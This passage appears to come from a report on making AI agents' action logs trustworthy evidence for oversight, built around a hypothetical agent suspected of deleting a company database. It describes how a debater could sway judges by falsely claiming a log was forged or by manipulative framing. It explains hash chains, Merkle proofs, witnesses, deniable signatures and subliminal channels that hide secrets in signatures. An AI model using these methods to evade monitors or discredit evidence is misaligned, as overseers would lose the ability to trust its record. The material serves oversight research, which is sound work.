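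For some questions, new evidence can replace the disputed record. The research agent that Buhl and colleagues imagine works in an isolated data centre and sends back something like a scientific paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The original run might be gone, but if a debater said the agent had made up its results, the developers could repeat the experiment. Repetition works less well when chance affects the outcome, because a genuine result may not recur exactly. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater can present a possible but very unlikely outcome as typical. Repeating an experiment also can't establish who deleted a database last week.

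Bob may not need to win the argument about authenticity if he can persuade the judge that nobody can settle it. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified, because some questions are too hard. They also warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Overseers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might miss an unjustified plea that the other debater couldn't refute.

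A debate can then end without an answer. The debate protocol in Buhl and colleagues gives no answer when an argument is too sensitive, which they think makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. For the company with the missing database, an undecided debate would be safe only if the agent stayed suspended by default.

### Persuasion with the facts held fixed

Experiments show that debaters can sway human judges without altering the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University asked 369 people to read debates between AI systems about detective puzzles. One system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used one of four manipulative styles: repeating an early framing, arguing fallaciously, using jargon or going on at length. On average, this moved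 verdicts towards the manipulative side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four styles had similar effects, but the study was too small to establish the effect of any one style separately.

The size of the shift may differ in ordinary debates, because the researchers told the models which style to use and kept only those manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge in a pretest. Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63 percent) than when it spoke second (41 percent).

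The experiment did not test trust attacks. Both debaters worked from the same story, and their instructions barred them from inventing facts or using outside evidence. They could argue about what a footprint meant, but the judges had no reason to wonder whether someone had planted a false description of it. The 8.6 points therefore measure how much presentation can move a judge when the judge can trust the facts. The effect of a trust attack could be larger or smaller.

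In the same study, 242 of the 369 participants explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, and those who focused on other things, such as motive, were right 46 percent of the time. More careful readers may have been more likely to mention physical evidence, so telling judges to concentrate on it might not help. But if relying on physical evidence did make judges more accurate, a debater who could cast doubt on it would push them back towards motive and character.

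A rule against false statements wouldn't prevent this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even when a debate verifies the right claim, truthful but selectively framed evidence can lead the judge to a misleading interpretation. For example, Bob can truthfully say that six engineers had write access to the server and leave the judge to imagine that one of them typed the entry.

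### When an honest opponent can expose a false denial

A supporter of debate could reply that a false claim of forgery is just another lie, and that an honest opponent will expose it. Debate should work that way, and sometimes it would. Suppose Bob says that an engineer typed the 2:14 entry by hand and that the agent never sent the command. Alice shows the judge the provider's copy of the agent's messages, which contains the command. If both sides accept that copy, Bob loses the argument and shows the judge that he will lie.

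This reply works best when Bob has to commit himself. In the image game with six pixels, the honest program won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4 percent when any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar. A debater who says only that somebody could have forged the log is similarly free to avoid committing to one story. If Alice rules out one engineer, Bob can suggest another, or an intruder. Whether overseers should make him say who forged it and how is a question about burdens of proof.

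Alice also needs to know more than the judge does. In the experiments with images and stories, both debaters had seen the original. In the database case, neither debater saw the deletion, and Alice may have only the log file that the judge already has. She might think the denial unlikely but be unable to refute it. She would be like a debater facing an obfuscated argument, except that more computing power wouldn't help her. She would need access to the provider's copies or the server's login records, and an operator that wanted the doubt to last could refuse to grant it.

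Sincerity might give her a small advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. But the questions in that experiment had no correct answers, so the result doesn't show that judges would side with the truth. Sincerity would also help Bob if he mistakenly believed that someone had forged the log.

Even good evidence from Alice doesn't help if the judge treats the exchange as one debater's word against the other's. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the two combinations of models where debate didn't help, judges checked answers much less often once a critic had spoken. Telling judges to investigate for themselves may not be enough. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI system's answers to difficult questions and had them research the answers online. Participants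 became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. The experiment didn't involve debate, but a judge who already suspected the log might likewise become more suspicious after researching it.

The word limits that stop debaters from winning by length could also favour a false denial. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per turn. Bob can claim in about five words that someone forged the log. Alice has to explain what the provider's copies are, who keeps them and why the engineer couldn't have changed them, which leaves her little room to argue about whether the agent broke its rules. Overseers could avoid this by settling authenticity in a separate debate, with its own word limit, before the main one.

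## What tamper-evident logs prove

Tamper-evident logs can put it beyond dispute, for both sides in a debate about the 2:14 entry, that the log file hasn't changed since that night. Cryptographers have known how to build such logs since the 1990s. The investigator doesn't have to trust whoever kept the file in the meantime, but she needs an earlier fingerprint of it that they couldn't alter.

### Fingerprints and chains

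A hash function produces the fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. There are more possible files than 32-byte strings, so some files must share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Finding such a pair by trying files at random would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

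Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, traces the idea of linking hashes to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who used it to timestamp documents. In a hash chain, each hash covers a new entry together with the hash before it. Suppose the company's log for that night has four entries. The agent reads a customer's record at 2:11, lists old tables at 2:12, sends the deletion command at 2:14 and closes a support ticket at 2:15. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of text, the logging software computes:

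h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ entry 4)

At 2:16 it sends h₄ to the company's outside auditor. The next day, a manager who wants to protect the agent edits entry 3 to name an engineer instead. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Hash before the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9f3a | 9f3a |
| 2 | 41c7 | 41c7 |
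| 3 | b82e | 06d5 |
| 4 | 5d10 | e97b |

If the manager leaves the stored hashes alone, entry 3 no longer produces b82e, and anyone who checks the file will notice. If he recalculates the last two hashes, the file passes its own checks, and the forgery can be detected only because the file now ends in e97b while the auditor's copy of the final hash is 5d10.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested two kinds of forgery on a hash-chained log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. When they edited or deleted an entry without recalculating the later hashes, checking the chain revealed the change at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed the change to the last entry, which no later hash covers. Checking the chain never revealed the second kind of forgery, an alternative continuation of the log with correct hashes of its own, but comparing the log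 with fingerprints published elsewhere revealed it every time.

### Checking one entry among a million

Chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to a log of a million entries, the investigator would have to recompute almost a million hashes, and she would need the later entries to do it. A Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. For the four-entry log:

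A = H(entry 1), B = H(entry 2), C = H(entry 3), D = H(entry 4)

AB = H(A ‖ B), CD = H(C ‖ D)

root = H(AB ‖ CD)

The root is the fingerprint of the whole log. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the investigator the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of two hashes, D and AB. She hashes the entry to get C, joins C with D to get CD, and joins AB with CD to get the root. If her result matches the root that the auditor received, the entry is unchanged. She doesn't have to see the other three entries, which may contain customers' data.

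Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings turn one entry into 1,048,576, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A log's root changes as entries are added, so an auditor with yesterday's root needs to know that today's log still contains yesterday's entries. Suppose two more entries arrive, with a combined hash EF. The new root is H(root ‖ EF), where "root" is the old one. The company sends the auditor EF as a consistency proof, and she hashes the old root together with EF and compares the result with the new root. If the manager had edited entry 3 in the meantime, the left half of the tree would have a different hash and the comparison would fail. Logs of other sizes may need more hashes, but again only about 20 for a million entries. Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach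 with a tree design that makes both kinds of proof this short.

The last component is a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries, the time and the log operator's digital signature. The operator signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This makes it harder for the operator to deny having issued a root. If the company signs two heads that both cover four entries but have different roots, the pair is proof of misconduct, no matter who presents it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, applies these methods across the internet.

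### When an intruder steals the key

An intruder who breaks into the log server at 3 a.m. may find the signing key there. With an ordinary key, he could rewrite the whole night's log and sign the new version. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a remedy in 1999, in which the key changes with every entry. After sealing an entry, the software hashes the current key to produce the next one and erases the old one:

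K₂ = H(K₁), K₃ = H(K₂), K₄ = H(K₃), and so on

The intruder who steals K₅ can calculate every later key, but to get K₃ he would have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. So he can't produce a valid seal for an altered 2:14 entry. Cryptographers call this forward security. The person who checks the log needs K₁, so someone has to keep a copy where the intruder can't reach it.

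Forward security protects only the entries written before a break-in. If the intruder had control of the server by 2:10, he could have written the 2:14 entry himself and sealed it with the right key. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system. The intruder could also cut off the end of the log, leaving a shorter log with valid seals. To detect that, someone outside needs to know how many entries there were.

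### One log, two versions

If the company were dishonest, it could also keep two logs, showing its insurer one in which the agent deleted the database and its customers one in which an engineer did. Both logs would have valid chains, trees and signatures, so neither the insurer nor the customers could detect this split view from their own copy.

They could discover it by comparing tree heads, or independent witnesses can do that for them. Each witness remembers the last head it saw, asks for a consistency proof whenever the log grows, and signs the new head only if the proof is valid. Evaluators then reject any head that lacks enough witness signatures. The witnesses don't have to read the entries, so the company doesn't have to show them customers' data.

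Suppose there are five witnesses and evaluators require three signatures. Two versions of the log would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do. If evaluators required four signatures, the company would need to corrupt at least three witnesses. But then an attacker could stop the log from getting any valid heads by knocking two witnesses offline, and the scheme would have to fall back on its default.

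Publishing the fingerprints can serve the same purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish each one on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. They argue that this is most useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They think a shared log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for a company and a regular auditor.

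### Logs built for AI agents

These methods are still unusual in the tools that companies use to monitor their agents. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that made stored records tamper-evident.

*Agent Flight Recorder* is a prototype that would suit the case of the missing database. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which rules checked the proposal, whether a person approved it, what command ran and what changed. It also records the material the agent had read, the versions of its code and who delegated the task, but not the model's reasoning. The proposed and executed commands have separate fields, so if the model had proposed a harmless query and the server had received a deletion command, the investigator would look for the fault between the model and the server.

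Sealing adds little delay. The median time to record an action was 48 microseconds, versus 20 for a plain log, and each action took up 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1 percent of actions took 30 milliseconds or more, because the software was preparing a fingerprint for the blockchain. The prototype publishes one fingerprint per batch of actions, so smaller batches cost more but leave less time for an intruder to rewrite an action before its fingerprint is public. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated this trade-off for an agent that takes one action per second, with fingerprints published on a low-cost blockchain built on Ethereum.

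| Actions per batch | Longest wait for publication | Cost per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 |

On Ethereum itself, batches of 100 would cost $6,885. The design doesn't cover actions that bypass the recorder or messages agents exchange by other routes. An operator can also delay publication while deciding what the record should contain, so an outsider has to watch for late fingerprints. Most of the evidence for the system comes from simulated actions on one computer, and the system's designers chose the attacks.

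*NovaFabric* seals a whole session instead of single actions. It records the agent's calls to models and tools, human approvals, and the effects on files and networks, then adds a signature, an outside timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. A company can remove passwords from the record before sharing it, and the seal includes a signed statement of the removal. The software rejected all three kinds of tampering in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests. It lost no records when 314 machines sent them at once, but it accepted only about 62 submissions per second, and the slowest 1 percent took at least 27 seconds. Only two of ten sessions with tools ran to the end when replayed from stored model responses. The design excludes the model's internal reasoning and assumes that whoever holds the signing key is honest.

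Other designs have narrower aims. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) makes every sealed item the same length, because in a clinical trial an unusually long one might reveal that a patient has extensive medical notes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that keeps a tamper-evident record and checks, in less than ten microseconds, whether the agent has authority for each action.

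### What a valid seal leaves open

If the auditor received a fingerprint at 2:16, nobody can plausibly say that an engineer edited the 2:14 entry later that week. If the investigator had put the chance of forgery at 10 percent and thought nine-tenths of that risk came from later edits, the fingerprint would reduce the chance to 1 percent. With the earlier figures for a single log entry, the probability that the agent deleted the database would then rise from 50 to 84 percent.

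The remaining 1 percent covers entries that were false from the start. The harness that Dai and colleagues altered sealed its own false records, and every seal was valid. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that a key's custodian can sign a false record and that no later check would detect it. An engineer who controlled the harness at 2:14 could have deleted the database and made the harness log the deletion as the agent's, and that false entry would carry a valid seal. The agent can still claim this happened, but the claim is narrower than "someone forged the log" because it requires a person who controlled the harness at that minute, and the investigator can look for one. It also matters who held the keys at that minute, especially to outsiders who trust neither the company nor its agent.

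Omissions are harder to find. An engineer might have told the agent at 2:13 to delete the database, using a channel that the harness doesn't record. The log would be authentic, unchanged and accurate about the deletion, but the investigator would blame the wrong party. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. Their published fingerprints would reveal a missing batch, but not an action that never reached the recorder. *NovaFabric* caught every expected call to a model or connected tool, but its records covered only about 65 percent of the types of evidence that its ten test scenarios should have produced. An attacker can truthfully point to such gaps even if nothing important is missing.

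A company can also lose or destroy a sealed entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the details of each action and stores them separately from the hashes. If the company deleted the details of the 2:14 action, the investigator could still tell from the remaining record that the agent had used the database at that time and that the details had once existed, but she couldn't recover the command from its hash.

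Even a true and complete log can mislead someone who reads it through faulty software. The seal's hashes cover only the stored bytes, so they would still match if the software displayed entries wrongly or left some out. If the investigator's dashboard converts the server's time zone wrongly, a deletion from the previous evening could appear at 2:14 a.m., when only the agent was working. A filter might also hide the engineer's login two lines above the deletion.

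Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, exploited a related gap in C2PA, a standard for signing photographs and recording their origin. He produced a picture of winning lottery numbers with a valid timestamp from hours before the draw. The timestamping service had worked properly, but the standard lets a file exclude some of its bytes from the signature, so he could change what the picture showed without invalidating the seal. To guard against this, the investigator should find out exactly which bytes the seal covers, check them with a program from another source, and read the original entry as well as the dashboard. A model that acts as evaluator needs the same protection, because other software controls what text it receives.

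### Weaknesses in unnamed algorithms

All these guarantees assume that the cryptography works. On 2 December 2026, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government offices announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

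The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to resist attack by quantum computers. They said the public faces no immediate threat. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. NIST (2026) also expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

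Today's digital signatures rely mainly on elliptic curves and RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the NSA had told organisations to look for several types of algorithm, including 256-bit elliptic curves, but not RSA. He concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use one of these curves, P-256, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

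Hash functions are probably safe. The items on the NSA's list all concern signatures or key exchange. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, builds its signatures out of hash functions such as SHA-256, so a serious break of SHA-256 would probably have affected that standard too. Kao proves, without relying on signatures, that anyone who could make two different chains end in the same hash could also find a collision in the hash function. Proving that an entry came from the right source requires both secure signatures and a sound hash function. A break in signatures would therefore threaten a log's authenticity, but an auditor with an earlier fingerprint could still check its integrity.

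### Why vagueness helps someone deny a signature

In September 2026, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* reported an attack that is practical against 1,024-bit RSA keys, a length already considered out of date. If the company's lawyers cited that attack to disown a signature, the investigator could check the length of the company's key and reject the excuse if it was 3,072 bits.

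She can't do this with a weakness that nobody has described. The lawyers could say that two leading laboratories have found flaws in cryptography now in use, and that nobody can show that the company's signature is unaffected. Both statements might be true, and they would let the company disown a tree head it had signed. If a customer produced two conflicting heads, both signed by the company, the company could call one a forgery instead of admitting that it kept two logs.

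The investigator would have trouble finding an expert to settle the matter, and the lawyers could quote whichever expert suited them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

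She also can't work out what a forgery would have cost. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, estimates that extracting a key from a security chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a thief would do better to attack the chip. But Garrett has no idea what breaking P-256 costs, so he can't compare the two.

She can still ask who would have forged the log. A forger would have needed a method that its known discoverers are keeping secret, and would have had to use it on a customer-service log that six engineers could already edit. That makes a cryptographic forgery much less likely than an ordinary one, though she can't say by how much. A forger with a stolen or broken key could also sign a new tree head, but couldn't change the fingerprint the auditor received at 2:16.

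Blockchains offer only limited protection, because Ethereum accounts also sign with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If the weakness extends to that curve, a forger could publish false fingerprints in the company's name. Bindschaedler and colleagues limit the damage with a rule that when two fingerprints are published for the same batch, the earlier one counts. Old fingerprints would therefore remain valid as long as the blockchain's history stayed intact, but a forger might publish the next one before the company could.

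### Renewing old seals

A genuine signature becomes less useful as evidence once people can forge others like it. Suppose the company signed its tree head with P-256 in 2026, and by 2030 anyone can forge such signatures. A forger could then date a new head 2026, and an investigator couldn't tell it from the real one by its signature.

A timestamp made in the meantime would solve this. The company sends a timestamping service a hash that covers the log, the tree head and the old signature. The service signs a statement that Buchanan paraphrases as "yes, I saw this hash at this timestamp". If it does so in January 2027 with a post-quantum signature, the investigator in 2030 will know that the P-256 signature already existed in January 2027, when forging it was much harder. The 2030 forger can't get a 2027 timestamp for a new forgery.

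The post-quantum signature will eventually need replacing too. Each renewal has to happen before the previous protection fails, and it has to cover all the earlier signatures and timestamps so that the record can still be traced back to the original. If the hash function is weakening, a new signature on the old hashes isn't enough, because a forger might find another file with the same hash. The custodian then has to hash the original files again with a stronger function, which is possible only if it still has them.

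ML-DSA, the post-quantum scheme Valsorda recommends, has signatures of up to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. Signing every entry with it would make the log about ten times larger, but signing once per batch of 100 would add only 46 bytes per entry. Old hardware is a bigger obstacle. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. A company with such chips could keep using them and get the post-quantum timestamp from an outside service.

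Renewal can't remove doubt about the period before it. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses have always existed, so someone else might have found them first and forged a signature in 2026. A timestamp from January 2027 would preserve that forgery just as it would a genuine signature. The auditor's fingerprint from 2:16 would expose it, because she can compare two hashes without relying on any signature.

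## Proof that convinces someone who trusts neither side

The fingerprint that the auditor received at 2:16 persuades people who trust the auditor. Customers who lost data may not trust the auditor, because the company chose it and pays its fees. The company and the auditor could work together to write a new log and agree on a matching fingerprint. The customers need transferable proof, which is evidence that persuades a third party who suspects both the accused and the accuser. To check whether a record is transferable proof, they can list everyone who could have forged the record.

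### Shared keys and signatures

Suppose the company and the auditor share a secret key, K. For each log entry, the company's software combines K with the entry to produce a short authentication code. The auditor repeats the calculation, and if the codes match, the entry came from someone who has K. The auditor knows it didn't write the entry, so the company must have. Customers can't tell which of the two wrote it, because either could have produced the code. Giving customers K would let them check the code, but it would also let them forge entries.

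In *The Practice of Authentication* (1986), the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons describes a military version. The sender and receiver hold matching sealed packets, each containing a short random sequence. The sender opens his packet, adds the sequence to his message and encrypts both. If the sequence is 20 bits long, an outsider has about one chance in a million of producing a message that the receiver will accept. But the receiver has everything he needs to write such a message himself. Simmons points out that a dishonest receiver may attribute forged messages to the sender, or a dishonest sender may disavow genuine ones. He calls this the customer-broker scenario. A customer who has lost money on an order might tell his broker that he never placed it.

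A digital signature narrows the possible signers of an entry to whoever holds the private key. Because checking the signature takes only the public key, customers can give a signed entry to a court or a newspaper without making it weaker evidence.

If only the company holds the key, its signature is strong evidence against the company but weak evidence in its favour. If customers use the signed 2:14 entry to demand compensation, the company can dispute it only by explaining why it signed a false record that hurts it, or by saying that someone stole its key. If the company uses the same entry to sue the model provider, the provider can reply that the company could have signed anything.

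### Seismometers on an adversary's soil

Engineers faced a harder version of this problem during the Cold War. A country (the monitor) that wants to check whether another (the host) is secretly testing nuclear weapons can learn a lot from seismometers on the host's territory. Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on the problem for nearly two decades. Simmons (1988) summarised the result in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. He assumed that both sides would cheat if they could.

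Protecting the seismometers was fairly simple. Engineers would put them in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete, so that the instruments would detect any attempt to reach them. But the readings still had to leave the host's territory. The host might alter them or send an old recording of a quiet day, and the monitor might invent an explosion.

Encrypting the station's messages with a key known only to the monitor would have exposed changes by the host. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the station adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits together. A block substituted by someone without the key has only one chance in 65,536 of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros. However, the host couldn't read the encrypted messages, so it couldn't tell whether the station was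 sending seismic readings or military secrets.

The monitor could deal with that objection by giving the host the key to each message after the message arrived. It couldn't share the key earlier, because with this kind of encryption anyone who can decrypt a message can also forge one. The host therefore had to trust the monitor until it got the key, and by then any secrets in the message would have left the country.

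Public-key cryptography removed the delay by using separate keys to encrypt and decrypt. The host could have the decryption key from the start and read every message before forwarding it, but couldn't forge messages. This satisfied the host and the monitor but left other governments in doubt. The monitor knew the encryption key, so if it announced that the host had tested a bomb, the host could say the monitor had made up the readings.

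The scheme Simmons presented in 1988 combines two or more authentication channels, each with its own secret key. The host contributes one, the monitor another, and third parties can add theirs. A reading counts only if it passes every check. An undetectable forgery would require all the contributors to collude, so any contributor that trusts its own part can rely on the reading. Everyone can read the data throughout.

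A host caught cheating might still deny that the evidence is genuine. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's security engineering textbook, mentions that a treaty partner could repudiate a message by saying that a defector had leaked the key. Joint channels weaken this excuse, because a neutral country that had contributed a channel would know that its own key was still secret. To remove the excuse altogether, designers had the equipment generate its keys after both sides had sealed it, so no official ever knew them.

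The host would still suspect hidden functions if the monitor built the equipment. One answer was for the builder to supply several identical devices and let the other side choose some to take apart. If one of twenty devices were rigged and inspectors dismantled nineteen at random, the rigged one would have a 5 percent chance of being installed in the ground. David Chaum considered similar methods for computers in his 1982 dissertation, *Computer Systems Established, Maintained and Trusted*. Mutually suspicious groups could each supply part of a protective vault, designed so that any group that trusted its own part could trust the whole. Alternatively, they could publicly pick components at random from a large store.

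### A secret inside a signature

Signatures could also leak secrets. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. The United States would move 100 missiles around 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether the silo held a missile and sign the report in a way that the Soviets could verify and the Americans couldn't forge. Each report was supposed to contain a single bit of information, yes or no.

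Many signature schemes allow more than one valid signature on the same message. In one devised by Taher ElGamal, p is a large prime number, ω is a public number and u is the private key. To sign a message m, the device picks a random number r, computes x = ω^r (mod p), and then finds the y that satisfies

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

The signature consists of x and y. Someone who also knows u can use this equation to work out r. The device can therefore use a secret message in place of the random number r, and its accomplice can read the message while everyone else sees an ordinary valid signature.

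Even a crude version of this channel would have ruined the missile plan. A sensor could try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature matched its silo's number, which would take about a thousand attempts. Ten bits are enough to identify any of 1,000 silos, so the Soviet Union could then have targeted the 100 that held missiles. Signature schemes that involve no random choice remove this channel.

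An auditor's signing device in an AI company's data centre would pose the same risk. If each signature hid ten bits, 26 signatures could leak a 256-bit encryption key. A company may therefore have a legitimate reason to refuse to install a sealed device it can't inspect.

Later monitoring systems kept much of this design. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, recommended public-key methods for treaties with many members, and authentication at every critical station. Another Sandia paper from that year, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, raised the concern that the data centre serving the whole network could be a single point of failure. In *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019), the sensors are door switches, motion detectors and cameras. Each sensor signs its data at the source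 and numbers its messages, which would reveal a gap like those in the Canadian military's logs. Each sensor's enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering. An intruder can therefore stop a sensor from reporting more easily than make it send false data, so how the overseers respond when one stops reporting matters a great deal.

### Answering a false accusation

Treaty monitoring uses a few instruments that only take readings, but AI agents exchange messages with many other systems, any of which might be at fault. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a method for networks like this, whose computers belong to owners with different interests.

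Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of what it sends and receives. When it sends a message, it attaches a signed hash that commits it to everything in its log so far. The recipient logs the message and signature, then returns a signed acknowledgement. The sender can't later deny the message, and the recipient can't invent one without the sender's signature.

Other computers act as witnesses. They collect the signed hashes and check that all the hashes belong to one log, which exposes a computer that keeps two versions. They also replay the log through a trusted copy of the software. If the copy's messages differ from those in the log, the log and its signatures are proof of misbehaviour that any other computer can check. When a computer ignores messages or doesn't hand over its log, the witnesses can't tell whether it is misbehaving or just slow, so they mark it as suspected until it responds.

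The system offers two guarantees. First, if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest one, every honest computer will eventually have proof against it or an accomplice, or will suspect one of them indefinitely. Second, no honest computer will ever convict another honest computer or suspect it forever, because the accused can always clear itself by producing its log or acknowledging the message.

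Suppose an outside firm hosts the company's database. With PeerReview, the firm's log of the 2:14 deletion would include the signature of the company's harness. The firm couldn't produce that signature if the harness never sent the command, and if the harness did send it, the company couldn't plausibly say that the firm made up the entry. Either side could settle the dispute by sending a short section of the log. The third premise of the argument against oversight is that making an accusation takes less effort than answering it, but here answering takes almost no effort once the system is running.

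The guarantees hold only if every computer's signing key is secure and either the computer or at least one of its witnesses is honest. In a network of 1,000 computers where up to 100 might be faulty, each computer needs 100 witnesses to be certain of meeting the second condition. Six are enough if the owners accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that some computer has only faulty witnesses. That figure assumes that faults occur at random, and it would not hold if an owner could choose its own witnesses.

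PeerReview also can't check information that comes from outside the network. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Similarly, PeerReview couldn't show whether an engineer had typed the deletion command. Replaying a log also requires software that always responds the same way to the same input, and a language model's replies often vary. Witnesses could replay the harness using the recorded replies, but they would have to trust those replies unless the model provider had signed them. If one company runs both the harness and the database, it has both keys, so the two signatures are little better evidence than one.

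### Systems designed to be deniable

People sometimes want to be sure who they are talking to without creating proof that would convince other people. In 2004 Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer introduced off-the-record messaging to make online chat more like a private conversation. The software uses signatures to confirm who is taking part, but authenticates messages with codes made from a shared key. Each person knows that the other wrote a message because nobody else has the key, but neither can prove it to an outsider. The software also publishes old authentication keys once it no longer needs them, so that anyone could have forged the old messages.

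By contrast, email came to provide proof that outsiders can check, mostly by accident. Mail providers use a standard called DKIM to sign outgoing messages so that the receiving server can detect a forged sender. The signature is only needed on delivery, but people can often still check it years later. When WikiLeaks published emails stolen from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, some Democrats suggested that some had been doctored. Readers could test this for many of the emails by checking their DKIM signatures.

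Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued in 2020 that email providers were giving thieves and blackmailers a way to prove that stolen emails were real. He asked Google to change its signing keys regularly and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge a signature on an old email, so a valid signature would no longer show that the email was genuine.

His proposal is reasonable for private letters, but an AI operator could use the same method to disown its logs. If it published its old signing keys, perhaps in the name of customers' privacy, or arranged for them to leak, it could claim that anyone might have forged the logs. To guard against this, customers need an independent timestamp showing that each signature existed while its key was still secret. Without one, the signature won't be good evidence years later.

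Overseers should also check what kind of signature an operator offers them. A designated-verifier signature convinces only the people it names, because anyone else would know that those people could have produced it themselves. An auditor could use one to confirm that a log came from the operator, but couldn't use it to prove this to a court.

### Who should hold the keys to an agent's log

An AI company could adapt Simmons's joint channels by having its auditor and a regulator also sign its log. They would need to sign each batch of entries within seconds or minutes, before anyone had much reason or time to alter it.

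The parties also have to decide how many signatures make a record valid. If all three must sign, one stolen key isn't enough to forge a record, but any one party can block the log by refusing to sign. Accepting any two signatures avoids this, but the company and an auditor that depends on its fees could then forge a record without the regulator. Requiring signatures from the regulator and one of the others would prevent that.

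| Arrangement | Who could forge a valid seal | Who could block one |
|---|---|---|
| Company and auditor share a key | Either of them | The company |
| Company signs alone | The company | The company |
| Company and auditor both sign | Both together | Either of them |
| Company, auditor and regulator all sign | All three together | Any one of them |
| Any two of the three sign | Any two together | Any two together |
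| Regulator and one other sign | Regulator with either of the others | Regulator alone, or the other two together |

Anyone who steals a party's key can forge in that party's place. Whatever the rule, the company can also keep an entry out of the log before anyone signs it.

The parties can split one key among themselves instead of making separate signatures. George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently invented the method, called secret sharing, in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The company gets the point (1, 10), the auditor (2, 13) and the regulator (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis, but one point alone is consistent with any key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different arithmetic. Whoever reassembles the key can then sign anything.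 A threshold signature is safer because it lets the holders sign together without putting the key in one place.

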